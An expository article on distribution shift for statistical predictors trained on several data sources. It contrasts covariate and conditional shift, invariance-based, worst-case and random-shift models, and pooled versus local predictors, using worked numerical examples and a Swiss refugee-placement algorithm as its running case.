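# Random and adversarial distribution shift: which changes between data sources a pooled predictor can tolerate

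## Data sources, pooled predictors and two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplies a statistical predictor's data and the population in which people use the predictor. For example, one hospital treats older patients than another, or a labour market changes from one year to the next. Predictors often perform worse under such shifts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites Epic's sepsis risk model, which hundreds of US hospitals use and which has performed substantially worse there than Epic claimed.

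Many predictors are trained on data from several populations. Each population that supplies data is a source: a hospital, a region, a year. The population for which someone wants predictions is the target, and it may or may not be one of the sources. The simplest approach is to pool all the data and train one model on it. How well that model predicts for a given target depends on how the sources differ, and any guarantee depends on what one assumes about those differences. They may be the sum of many small chance differences, or they may persist in one direction. An analyst can also make neither assumption and prepare for the most harmful difference within some limit. Statisticians call this last approach adversarial, even when no one is causing the differences deliberately. It concerns whole populations, unlike research on tiny alterations to a single image that make a classifier fail.

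### The placement of asylum seekers in Switzerland

Switzerland divides its asylum seekers among 26 cantons, and for years officials did so at random. In 2018 the State Secretariat for Migration began to test an algorithm from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group with branches at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. According to AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration*, the algorithm suggests the canton where a person has the best chance of finding a job. The lab's announcement (Immigration Policy Lab, 2018) described a pilot with two thousand people. Half would be placed with the algorithm's guidance and half at random, and the two groups' employment would be compared over the following years.

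To suggest a canton, the algorithm needs to predict how each person would fare in every canton, including the 25 where that person will never live. In *CTRL Your Shift*, Jain and Bansak (2025) treat this as a multi-source problem, with each canton as a source. Their Swiss records cover adults whom the authorities assigned to a canton between 2018 and 2022, and the outcome is whether a person found any work within two years. They write that in resettlement programmes generally, a single location can have between 50 and 4,000 rows of data.

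The problem is harder because the predictions are used for placement, which depends entirely on the differences between cantons. A model that gave each person the same chance of work in every canton might be quite accurate on average, but it would be useless for placement. The old system helps in one respect. It assigned people more or less at random, so the newcomers in one canton resembled those in another, and the cantons differed mostly in what happened to people after they arrived.

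### Two ways for sources to differ

Let X stand for the inputs that a source records about a person (also called covariates or features) and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two factors into

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X),

where P(X) describes who is in the population and P(Y | X) describes how the outcome depends on the inputs. Covariate shift is a difference in P(X) between two populations while P(Y | X) stays the same. Conditional shift is a difference in P(Y | X). Label shift is a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common but its patients show the same symptoms as before.

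Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in 2000, as *Beyond Reweighting* notes (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024). Usage still varies. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses "concept shift" for conditional shift, and Cai and colleagues write "Y | X shift". *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) lists covariate shift as any difference in P(X), without requiring P(Y | X) to stay the same. Most of the reassuring results about covariate shift depend on that requirement.

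Small numbers make the distinction concrete. Suppose that X is a yes-or-no characteristic, that Y = 1 means a person finds work, and that three sites have these rates:

| Site | Share with X = 1 | Rate of Y = 1 when X = 0 | Rate of Y = 1 when X = 1 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

Sites A and B differ by covariate shift. More people at B have the favourable characteristic, so more of them find work, but a person with given inputs has the same chance at either site. Sites A and C differ by conditional shift. They have the same mix of people, but the characteristic improves a person's chance of finding work less at C. The kind of shift can't be identified from the overall rates alone. Someone who saw only 0.29, 0.38 and 0.33 might think A's rates for given inputs would transfer worst to B, although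 they hold exactly there.

A model trained on pooled data from A and B learns the rates 0.2 and 0.5, which are correct for both sites. If the model is instead trained on equal amounts of data from A and C, it learns 0.25 and 0.45. For site A, these rates are 0.05 too high when X = 0 and 0.05 too low when X = 1, and for site C the errors are reversed. The errors cancel at each value of X in the combined data, so an analyst who checks the model's average error there will find nothing wrong unless they split the data by site.

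### The density ratio

Reweighting is a standard correction for covariate shift. It weights each data point by the density ratio, which is how much more likely that point is in one population than in another. Between B and A, the ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for X = 1 and 0.4/0.7, about 0.57, for X = 0. Weighting each person at A by this ratio gives A's sample the same mix of inputs as B. Its weighted employment rate becomes 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38, which is the true rate for B, calculated without any outcomes from B. With many inputs the ratio is hard to write down, so analysts commonly estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart, a method that Jin and colleagues mention among the usual ones.

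Reweighting does nothing for site C. A and C have the same inputs, so every weight equals 1 and the estimate stays at 0.29, where the truth is 0.33. The difference shows only in the density ratio of the whole data point, inputs and outcome together. Among people with X = 0, those who find work are 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times as likely at C as at A, and those who do not are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 times as likely. To compute these figures one needs outcomes from C. (In the random-shift model this joint ratio is itself a product of chance.)

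Comparing rates directly also requires people with the same X at both sites. If site A had contained nobody with X = 1, it would have had no rate for such people, and we could not have said whether B's rate of 0.5 was a change. Chen and Xia show that, where source and target inputs do not overlap, conditional shift as usually defined can take any value. Their own definition pairs each source input with nearby target inputs and compares outcomes across the pairs. Cai and colleagues restrict the comparison to inputs that are common in both populations.

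### Unrecorded covariates

The line between the two kinds of shift depends on which characteristics the sources record. Take sites A and C again and suppose that a second yes-or-no characteristic, U, also affects employment, in the same way at both sites. People without U find work at a rate of 0.1 when X = 0 and 0.6 when X = 1. For people with U the rates are 0.5 and 0.2. At site A a quarter of the people have U, whatever their X, and at site C half of them do. Averaging over U gives

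- site A: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2 when X = 0, and 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 when X = 1;
- site C: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 when X = 0, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 when X = 1.

These are the rates in the table. An analyst who records only X sees a conditional shift between sites A and C. If the analyst also records U, the same difference between the sites is pure covariate shift, which reweighting can repair.

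P(Y | X) is an average of P(Y | X, U) over the distribution of U among people with the same X, so a change in that distribution usually changes P(Y | X) too. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) describes a model that learns to predict heart disease from features such as obesity in the general population. A rehabilitation centre then uses the model on recent smokers. If nobody records smoking, the relation between obesity and heart disease differs sharply between the two groups. If smoking is the only difference between them, recording it turns the problem into covariate shift. Reddy and colleagues argue that such hidden variables usually influence both the inputs and the outcome. A change in one can then produce covariate, label and conditional shift at once.

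Cai and colleagues used American census data from West Virginia to train a model to predict whether a person had a job. They deliberately left out educational attainment, which tends to be higher in Maryland. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland, and they attributed much of the drop to conditional shift. When they added education to the inputs and trained a new model in West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

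That shift was constructed deliberately. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined a natural one, where the missing variable had to be found. Models that predicted high incomes in California did badly in Puerto Rico, and the relation of income to the inputs differed most among graduates in business and education. The researchers suspected that language was the missing variable, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. This improved performance in Puerto Rico for all 22 algorithms they tried, but brought no significant improvement in South Dakota. The covariates needed to turn conditional shift into covariate shift therefore depend on the pair of populations.

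Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, point out that when outcomes vary a lot among people with the same inputs, the data must be missing important variables, and those variables can change over time. Noisy outcomes are therefore more exposed to distribution shift. Employment two years after arrival is surely one such outcome.

### Pooled, local and corrected predictors

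A pooled predictor is one model trained on the combined data of all sources. It is usually trained by empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest total prediction error over every record from every source. A local predictor is trained on the data of one source only. Jain and Bansak, who call the two "global" and "local" models, note that pooling can blur the differences between locations, while separate models ignore the structure that locations share and have large errors where data are scarce.

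Pooling can reverse a relationship as well as blur it. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X inside every source, but a hidden variable shifts the sources relative to one another, so a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, which is the wrong direction for every source. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

The blur and the noise are usually compared in terms of excess risk, which is a predictor's expected loss on the target minus the expected loss of the best predictor in its class. The subtraction removes the error that no predictor in the class could avoid. With squared error as the loss and site A as the target, even a predictor that used the true rates of 0.2 and 0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.187, because individual outcomes vary. The predictor pooled from A and C is off by 0.05 for everybody, so its expected loss is 0.1895 and its excess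 risk is 0.0025, or 0.05 squared.

Suppose the pool contains many small sites, half like A and half like C, so that chance hardly affects the pooled rates. A local predictor at a site like A has no blur, but it has to estimate two rates from that site's n records. Chance adds about 0.41/n to its expected loss (0.2 × 0.8 for one group plus 0.5 × 0.5 for the other, divided by n). With 50 records that is 0.0082, more than three times the excess risk of the pooled predictor. With 4,000 records it is 0.0001. The two predictors do equally well at about 164 records, so in a country whose regions range from 50 to 4,000 records, neither predictor would be better for every region.

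A residual correction is meant to combine the advantages of the pooled and local predictors. The analyst first trains the pooled predictor, then fits a second model to its errors on the target (or on sources like the target) and adds the two predictions together. At site A, the second model should find corrections of −0.05 and +0.05. In this small example, a correction that uses each group's average error at one site reproduces the local predictor, including its noise. A correction helps when it is simpler than the relation it corrects, or when several similar sources can share it. Jain and Bansak propose this kind of sharing for the cantons.

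### What a guarantee would have to cover

All these sums assumed that the rates at each site were known. In practice the target may be a new site, or next year at an old one, and its rates may depart from the pooled ones by unknown amounts, say d₀ when X = 0 and d₁ when X = 1. If a share p of the people there have X = 1, the excess risk of the pooled predictor (its own noise aside) is

(1 − p) d₀² + p d₁².

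Covariate shift changes only p. If d₀ and d₁ are zero, the excess risk is zero for any mix of people, at least for a model flexible enough to have learned both rates. Conditional shift changes d₀ and d₁, and the excess risk then has no useful upper bound without some assumption about them. One option is to assume that neither exceeds 0.05 in size, which limits the excess risk to at most 0.0025 at every site where the assumption holds. Another is to treat d₀ and d₁ as draws from a distribution centred on zero. This gives an average excess risk, which may be far below the worst case but is little guide to the risk at any single site.

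Whether a pooled predictor remains useful, and with what guarantee, depends on the kind of shift. In the Swiss problem, the answer depends on why cantons differ. Bansak and colleagues think of social and economic change as the sum of thousands or millions of small, undirected changes in circumstances. Jain and Bansak base their theory on this view, and they state that the theory does not extend to adversarial shifts between locations.

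## Three ways of modelling a shift: invariance, worst case and chance

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that any guarantee needs some limit on how the target may differ from the sources. Researchers have set that limit in three main ways. These are easiest to compare through the density ratio of the whole data point between target and sources, which Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) use to classify models in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*. In covariate-shift models the ratio depends on X alone, worst-case models limit its size, and random-shift models treat all or part of it as random.

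With site A of the employment example as the source, the ratios for the other two sites are:

| Data point | Site B relative to A | Site C relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no work | 0.57 | 0.875 |
| X = 0, work | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| X = 1, no work | 2 | 1.2 |
| X = 1, work | 2 | 0.8 |

### Invariance: part of the distribution stays fixed

In the column for site B, the ratio changes with X but not with the outcome Y. This is covariate shift, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large as long as it keeps this form. Under label shift, the ratio depends on Y alone. Site C fits neither pattern. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025) call covariate and label shift sparse because they affect only a part of the system that generates the data, though they may be large.

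Other invariance-based methods search for the fixed part. Some learn a transformation of the inputs, called a representation, that behaves the same way in every source. Others look for the causes of Y. Eastwood and colleagues write that these methods usually assume that the mechanism that produces Y is the same in every population, while the inputs may change in any way. A predictor that relies only on the causes of Y then works however the inputs change. Suppose, for example, that language skills help people find work, and that people who find work move to larger flats. Flat size then predicts employment, but how strongly depends on local rents. A predictor that uses flat size as well as language skills may do better than one that uses only language skills in the city that supplied its data, but much worse in another city.

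Reweighting and structural methods can both cope with large shifts, but they need different data. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022) write in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* that reweighting usually requires some overlap between source and target. Causal and other structural methods do not need this overlap, but they typically need several sources to learn what stays the same.

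### Worst case: any distribution in a set

A worst-case analysis starts from a set U of distributions that the target might have. Statisticians call U an uncertainty set or an ambiguity set. The worst-case risk of a predictor f is its largest expected loss over U, and the aim is to find the predictor for which this is smallest:

min over f of [ max over P in U of E_P[loss(f(X), Y)] ].

Strictly, the inner maximum is a supremum, since U may contain no single worst distribution. The method is called distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes U as a family of distributions consistent with the available information. The formula does not depend on how likely the worst distribution is.

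One common choice of U is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within some distance of the training distribution P₀. The distance is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the target:

U = {P : KL(P ‖ P₀) ≤ ρ}, where KL(P ‖ P₀) = E_P[log(dP/dP₀)].

The divergence from site A is about 0.19 for site B and 0.026 for site C. A ball of radius 0.05 around A therefore contains C but not B. A covariate-shift model allows B but rules out C, so neither assumption implies the other.

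The worst distribution in the ball multiplies the probability of each data point by a factor that grows exponentially with the predictor's loss there, so it depends on the predictor. A predictor that uses A's rates gives people with X = 0 a 20% chance of work, so its largest losses come from those who do find work, and the worst distribution contains many more of them. In a ball just large enough to include site C, the worst-case expected loss is 0.236, compared with 0.187 at A and 0.229 at C. C happens to be almost as bad for this predictor as any distribution at its distance could be.

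The other common choice of U is the set of all mixtures of known groups,

U = {q₁P₁ + … + q_G P_G : every q_g ≥ 0, and the q_g sum to 1}.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses this set, with groups drawn from prior knowledge, to keep the possible targets realistic. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst-case risk is therefore the risk on the worst group, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) notes.

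When sites A and C are the groups, the pooled rates of 0.25 and 0.45 give an expected loss of 0.1895 at A and 0.2215 at C. Using C's own rates lowers the loss at C to 0.219, the minimum possible there, and raises the loss at A to 0.197. Since C still has the larger loss, the worst-case solution is C's local predictor, and A's records do not affect it.

The two kinds of set can also be combined. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier with an average error rate of about 24%, but as much as 80% on some classes. If U contains every mixture of classes, the worst target consists entirely of images from the class with the highest error rate. They judged this potentially "overly pessimistic" and allowed only mixtures within a KL ball around the training class frequencies.

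### Chance: many small changes with no direction

In a random-shift model, the density ratio in each small region of the joint space of inputs and outcomes is a random number with an average of one. The ratios for site C would be one draw, and those for another site would be a different draw. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call these shifts dense because every part of the distribution changes a little. They give the example of replication studies, in which several teams follow the same protocol but each makes many small, unintended errors.

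Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann distinguish a random shift from an adversarial one. A random shift is unbiased, so each event's probability, averaged over all possible draws, equals its original probability. It is also isotropic, meaning that equally probable events fluctuate equally. A shift aimed at one kind of patient would violate isotropy. Together with a requirement that rare events change very little, these conditions imply that a single number, the shift strength, governs how much every average fluctuates.

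One site is not enough to judge whether a shift is centred. Site C has 1.5 times as many people with X = 0 who find work as site A has, which could be chance. If ten independent sites all had a ratio near 1.5 for the same people, chance would be a poor explanation. For shifts over time, the corresponding condition is that one shift does not predict the direction of the next. Bansak and colleagues assume this and rely on the covariates to capture lasting trends in the labour market.

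### Four meanings of "adversarial"

In the worst-case formula, "adversary" is only a name for the inner maximum, which picks out the most harmful target population. An older literature on robust statistics studies a different problem, in which some of the training data are corrupt and the analyst wants to learn about the underlying clean population. For a pooled predictor, a whole source might be corrupt. If one of eleven equally large sites like A recorded the outcome backwards, the pooled employment rate for X = 0 would be 0.25 instead of 0.2.

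Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann observe that corrupt training data and a bad target call for opposite treatments. The analyst gives outlying points less weight to guard against corrupt data, but gives certain points more weight so that the predictor does well on a bad target. An analyst who finds an odd-looking source therefore has to decide whether its records are wrong or describe a real population.

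A third meaning of "adversarial" is a tiny alteration to a single image. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that the distance measures used in such attacks do not match how natural shifts occur. The word can also refer to people who strategically alter their own inputs because they know how a predictor will use them, such as a loan applicant who opens accounts to raise a credit score.

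The two kinds of adversarial shift that matter for pooling are corrupt sources, which arise when the pooled predictor is trained, and worst-case targets, which arise when it is used.

A shift can defeat averaging without an adversary of any kind. Suppose that each of K sources misses the target's employment rate by b + e, where b is the same for every source and e is an independent chance error with mean zero and variance τ². The average over the sources then has an expected squared error of

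b² + τ²/K.

With b = 0 and τ = 0.05, going from one source to 25 reduces this from 0.0025 to 0.0001. With b = 0.05, it stays above 0.0025 however many sources there are. Such a systematic shift may have ordinary causes. Jin and Rothenhäusler mention investigators' criteria for choosing participants, and hospitals that specialise in older or more severely ill patients.

### Sources drawn from a distribution of sources

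Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) treated data sources as random draws well before the random-shift model did. Its learner faces an environment of related tasks, such as recognising different people's faces. Each task is a joint distribution of X and Y, and a distribution Q determines which tasks the learner is likely to meet. The learner receives m examples from each of n tasks drawn from Q, and looks for a class of predictors that, for most tasks, contains a good one.

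In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, which extends a 2011 conference paper, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for targets with no recorded outcomes. In their main example, each source is a patient, each data point is a cell from that patient's blood, and the predictor identifies cells of a certain type. Both P(X) and P(Y | X) may differ between patients. Their method learns how the best classifier varies with P(X), so it can adapt to a new patient using only that patient's unlabelled cells. It would not help with sites A and C, where the inputs have the same distribution but the outcomes do not.

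Guarantees in this tradition usually concern an average over Q, which may conceal some very bad targets. Baxter limits their number with Markov's inequality. If the best predictor in the class has an average loss of 0.02 over tasks, then its loss can reach 0.1 on at most a fifth of them. Eastwood and colleagues build the limit into the objective. They minimise the α-quantile of the risk, which is the smallest t such that

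Pr(risk on a source drawn from Q ≤ t) ≥ α.

With α = 0.9, the predictor's risk is at or below this level at 90% of hospitals. Setting α = 0.5 gives the risk at the median hospital, and α = 1 gives the worst-case risk over all hospitals possible under Q.

These models treat sources as random but do not specify what a random source looks like. Q could produce a site like A half of the time and a site like C the other half. Sources would then differ by chance, and their deviations from the average of A and C would cancel in the long run, but this would not be a random shift in the dense sense. The share of people with X = 1 would be 0.3 at every site, while the share who have X = 0 and find work would be either 0.14 or 0.21. An analyst who measured the shift from the inputs would find none. Random reweighting of the joint distribution excludes this case because it perturbs both inputs and outcomes.

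The extra assumption makes it possible to learn from fewer sources. With an arbitrary Q, one has to see many sources to know how the next may differ, and Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is tight only when there are many sources. Under random reweighting, comparing many different averages between just two populations gives information about the strength of the shift.

Random-effects meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, makes a narrower assumption. Each study i has its own true effect θᵢ, such as the benefit of a drug, and these effects come from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, warn against reporting μ alone. They compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results agreed closely, with 80 invented studies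 whose results varied widely. Both sets gave the same estimate of μ with the same standard error but justify very different predictions about the next study.

Meta-analysis treats a single effect, or a few effects, as random in each study, and the variance τ² of one effect does not determine how much another varies. The random-shift model treats the whole joint distribution as random and applies the same shift strength to the average age, the employment rate and the relation between them. Traditional meta-analysis also treats the studies as independent, whereas Jeong and Rothenhäusler allow sources to be correlated, as California and Washington might be.

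### The objections to each approach

Critics of worst-case methods mostly say that they are too conservative. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) ask how far a distribution must move before an estimate changes sign. In one of their examples, a well-known small data set, the regression slope is 0.5. A shift with a KL divergence of about 0.77 can bring the slope to zero if every part of the distribution may change, but no shift can do so if only the distribution of X may change. Whether the estimate seems robust thus depends on whether U contains shifts that would never occur.

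The size of U is also hard to choose, because the size of the shift is generally unknown (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2022, *Calibrated inference*). Allowing for the worst case also widens the interval by an amount that more data from the same source cannot reduce. For the mean of a normal variable with variance 1, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann derive a worst-case interval whose half-width includes a term √(2ρ), where ρ is the radius of the KL ball. This term is about 0.23 standard deviations when ρ is set to the distance between sites A and C.

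If thousands of small changes separate two years of data, there may be no part of the distribution that stays invariant. Jin and Rothenhäusler cite several studies in which populations still differed substantially after adjustment for the recorded covariates. Bansak and colleagues add that neither worst-case nor invariance-based methods consistently beat ordinary empirical risk minimisation on the pooled data. This weakens the practical case for both approaches, but it does not show that real shifts are random.

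The weakness of the random-shift model is that people choose many of the differences between sources. Higgins and colleagues reject the idea that studies are a random sample of possible studies, because scientists design each one in the light of earlier results. They prefer to treat the similarity of effects as a judgement that, before seeing the results, one has no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. Anyone who knows of an important difference between the studies can't make that judgement without first accounting for it. Mixed models do this by treating the known difference as systematic and only the remaining variation as random.

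A worst-case bound holds whatever caused the shift, as long as U contains the true target. This is its main advantage when a single failure would be serious, or when someone's decision determines how the target will differ. For example, if a canton changed its rules on which asylum seekers may work, its employment rates would shift as a result, and an average over hypothetical cantons would be little help in estimating the error there.

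## How the random-shift model generates a new source

The random-shift model describes how to generate a new source from an existing population. Jeong and Rothenhäusler set it out for a single source in *Calibrated inference* and later extended it to many sources. In its simplest version, the target population is fixed and each source is a randomly distorted copy of it.

### The construction

Let P be the target's joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y. A new source arises in five steps:

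1. Cut the space of (X, Y) into m cells, each with probability 1/m under P.
2. For each cell j, draw a positive random weight W_j, independently of the other cells, from a distribution with mean 1 and finite variance.
3. Multiply the probability of cell j by W_j, keeping the proportions inside the cell as they are.
4. Divide by the average weight W̄, so that the probabilities again sum to one. Cell j now has probability W_j/(mW̄).
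5. Draw n records independently from the resulting distribution P′.

The density ratio of source to target is therefore W_j/W̄ throughout cell j.

For an example, take site A as the target and cut it into 100 cells. Many cells then contain people with the same X and the same Y, and one can think of these people as differing in ways that nobody recorded. Let each weight be either 0.55 or 1.45, with equal chance. One possible draw is:

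| Group | Number of cells | Sum of their weights | Probability in the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no work | 56 | 54.20 | 0.547 |
| X = 0, work | 14 | 15.80 | 0.159 |
| X = 1, no work | 15 | 15.45 | 0.156 |
| X = 1, work | 15 | 13.65 | 0.138 |

In the new source, the share of people with X = 1 is 0.29 instead of 0.30. The employment rate has risen from 0.20 to 0.23 for people with X = 0 and fallen from 0.50 to 0.47 for people with X = 1. P(X) and P(Y | X) have both changed, although no step of the recipe refers to either, because the cells divide inputs and outcomes jointly. A large weight on a cell of employed people with X = 0 makes people with X = 0 more common and raises the employment rate among them. P(Y | X) would stay the same only if employed and unemployed people happened to get the same average weight at each value of X.

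### How far an average moves

Let f be any function of a record, such as a person's age, or an indicator that equals 1 if the person works. Write f_j for its average in cell j, and E and E′ for averages over the target and source populations. Then

E′[f] − E[f] = (1/m) Σ_j (W_j − 1)(f_j − E[f]) / W̄.

With many cells W̄ is close to 1, and the gap is a sum of m independent terms with mean zero. Its variance is Var(W)/m times the average of (f_j − E[f])². If the cells are so small that f hardly varies inside them, this average is close to Var(f). The shift therefore contributes a variance of δ² Var(f), where

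δ² = Var(W)/m

is the shift strength. Drawing only n records from the source adds the usual Var(f)/n, so the gap between the source's sample average and the target mean has variance

(1/n + δ²) Var(f), approximately.

A sum of many small independent terms is also close to normally distributed. This is the distributional central limit theorem: as m and n grow at the same rate, the gap divided by the square root of this variance approaches a standard normal variable. If the analyst must also estimate the target mean, from n_t records, the bracket gains a term 1/n_t, as in Jin and Rothenhäusler. (In *Calibrated inference*, the symbol δ² stands for the whole inflation factor, 1 + n Var(W)/m.)

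In the example, the weights have a variance of about 0.2 and m = 100, so δ² is about 0.002. The employment rate at site A is 0.29, which gives Var(f) = 0.206. The rate in a new source typically differs from 0.29 by about two percentage points. Collecting more records from the new source does not reduce this difference.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler describe a second construction with the same behaviour. Some number of people are drawn at random from the target and treated as the entire population of the source, which is then sampled with replacement. With 500 people, the shift strength δ² is 1/500, or 0.002. A source with this shift strength is never worth more than 500 observations of the target, however many records it supplies. If it supplies 500 records, its effective sample size is 1/(1/500 + 0.002) = 250.

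Ordinary standard errors leave out the variance added by the random shift. With 10,000 records, the true variance is 1 + 10,000 × 0.002 = 21 times what the usual formula gives, so a confidence interval for the target mean is less than a quarter as wide as it should be. The spread among the records does not reveal this error, because the shift affects them all together. Any two records have a correlation of only 0.002 across repeated draws of the source, and it is impossible to tell from a single data set whether it came from P or from a distorted copy.

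### What the covariates reveal about the outcomes

The variance formula depends on f only through Var(f), so with δ² = 0.002, the average of any function in the source population typically moves by √0.002, or about 0.045, of that function's standard deviation. An analyst who has no outcomes from the target can therefore compare many covariate averages between the populations, estimate δ² from the gaps, and infer how far the outcomes have probably moved. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, use this to predict how much a new data source would improve a predictor before collecting outcomes from it.

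From the covariates we can estimate the size of the invisible shift, but only part of its direction. The gaps of two functions f and g have covariance δ² Cov(f, g), so if older people work less and the source is older than the target, we should expect a lower employment rate in the source, by the amount that an ordinary regression of work on age predicts. The rest of the employment gap could be positive or negative.

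Inferring the shift in outcomes from the shift in covariates requires an assumption that data on X cannot check. Jeong and Rothenhäusler sketch a variant in which the random weights affect only P(X) and leave P(Y | X) unchanged. The shift variance of the average of f is then δ² Var(E[f | X]). For the employment rate at site A, this gives a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points instead of two, although the covariates behave the same way in both versions. Outcomes may also shift more than one would expect from the covariates. Jin and Rothenhäusler suspect that this happens in American income data, and propose a sensitivity analysis that uses a larger δ² for the outcome.

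### Shifts within a subgroup

A predictor relies on conditional averages, such as the employment rate among people with given inputs. Let A be a subgroup of people with certain inputs, P(A) its share of the target population, and μ and μ′ the mean outcomes within A in the target and the source. Consider the function

φ(X, Y) = (Y − μ)/P(A) if X is in A, and 0 otherwise.

Its mean in the target is zero, and its mean in the source is (μ′ − μ) P′(A)/P(A). For a small shift, P′(A)/P(A) is close to 1, so the mean of φ moves by almost the same amount as the conditional mean. The variance of φ is Var(Y | A)/P(A). Applying the theorem to φ gives

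Var(μ′ − μ) ≈ δ² Var(Y | A)/P(A).

Suppose that δ² = 0.002, that A is a tenth of the population, and that half of the people in A find work, so Var(Y | A) = 0.25. The change in A's employment rate then has variance 0.002 × 0.25/0.1 = 0.005. Its standard deviation is about 0.07, so the rate typically moves by about seven percentage points. If half of the whole population found work, the overall rate would typically move by about two points.

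Conditional shift is therefore largest in small groups with unpredictable outcomes. If the inputs fully determined the outcome, Var(Y | A) would be zero in any group of people with identical inputs, and a random shift would be purely covariate shift. This result makes precise an earlier observation by Bansak and colleagues that noisy outcomes are more susceptible to distribution shift.

At site A, the formula gives standard deviations of 0.021 for the rate among people with X = 0 and 0.041 for the rate among those with X = 1. Site C, where each rate differs from A's by 0.1, would be a very unlikely draw at this strength because the gap for X = 0 is more than four standard deviations. A predictor that uses the exact rates of a new source would have an expected excess risk at site A of 0.002 × (0.16 + 0.25), or about 0.0008, the same as a local predictor trained on 500 records from A. The sum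 has one term for each group, so the excess risk from the shift increases with the number of groups a model distinguishes.

### Sources that shift together

When there are several sources, it also matters whether their distortions resemble each other. Jeong and Rothenhäusler came to this question through a pattern in data from GTEx, a project that measured gene expression in 44 human tissues from 450 donors. They treated each tissue as a source and picked 1,000 pairs of genes at random. For each pair, they averaged the product of the two standardised expression levels within each tissue, then plotted one tissue's averages against another's.

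The 1,000 products were almost uncorrelated with one another, so a high average for one pair of genes gives very little information about the average for another. Yet the points fell close to a straight line in some comparisons between tissues. A linear regression had an R-squared of 0.708 in one comparison and 0.017 in another. Jeong and Rothenhäusler knew of no earlier shift model that implied such a pattern. They suggest that overlapping donors and the closeness of some tissues may explain why these sources are related.

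To reproduce the pattern, they let the weights of different sources be correlated within the same cell. Let W^k be the weight that source k gives to a cell, and define the matrix Σ by

Σ_kl = Cov(W^k, W^l).

The gaps of sources k and l for a function f then have covariance (Σ_kl/m) Var(f), apart from sampling error. The shift strength of source k is Σ_kk/m. A positive Σ_kl means that events that are unusually common in one source tend to be so in the other. Each function contributes one pair of gaps, and for standardised, uncorrelated functions these pairs behave like independent draws from the same two-dimensional normal distribution. When plotted, the pairs form a line if the correlation is strong and a round cloud if it is weak. For 44 tissues, the 990 distinct entries of Σ describe the joint shifts of every possible function.

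Lines alone are weak evidence that the shifts are random, because two tissues in which the same genes are active together would produce a line under many models. The random-shift model predicts more specifically that standardised gaps are normally distributed with a single variance. Diagnostic plots of the gaps from one tissue, the brain cortex, were consistent with this prediction. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) reports a similar pattern in sales records from ten stores.

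If the sources shift independently, Σ is diagonal. If they are also equally strong, the model reduces to random-effects meta-analysis with τ² = δ² Var(f). Σ can also represent correlated sources. For data from successive years, each weight can equal last year's weight plus a random change, which makes neighbouring years more alike than distant ones. For regions, Jeong and Rothenhäusler give an example in which California's weights are 0.7 times Washington's plus 0.3 times Nevada's, plus noise. These correlations also determine how much weight each source should receive in a pooled predictor.

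Sources can be correlated even when cells are independent. California and Washington may both have too many young nurses, but this must be independent of whether either state has too many retired teachers.

### Cases that break the assumptions

The weights are not centred if, for example, every source recruits through job centres, so that cells of employed people have an average weight of 1.1. The expected employment rate in a source is then about 0.31 instead of 0.29. This two-point gap is no larger than a typical random shift at δ² = 0.002, but it recurs in every source. When such a shift depends only on recorded covariates, Jin and Rothenhäusler model it by multiplying the random weights by a fixed density ratio, and reweighting can correct for that ratio.

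An economic boom makes employed people of every kind more common at once, so the cells' weights do not shift independently. Suppose a boom multiplies the weight of every employed cell at site A by 1.2, and an equally likely slump multiplies it by 0.8. The employment rate moves four points, to about 0.33 or 0.25, while the share of people with X = 1 moves only about one point. An analyst who estimated δ² from the inputs would badly underestimate the shift in employment. Using more cells would not correct this, because a factor shared by all the employed cells does not average out.

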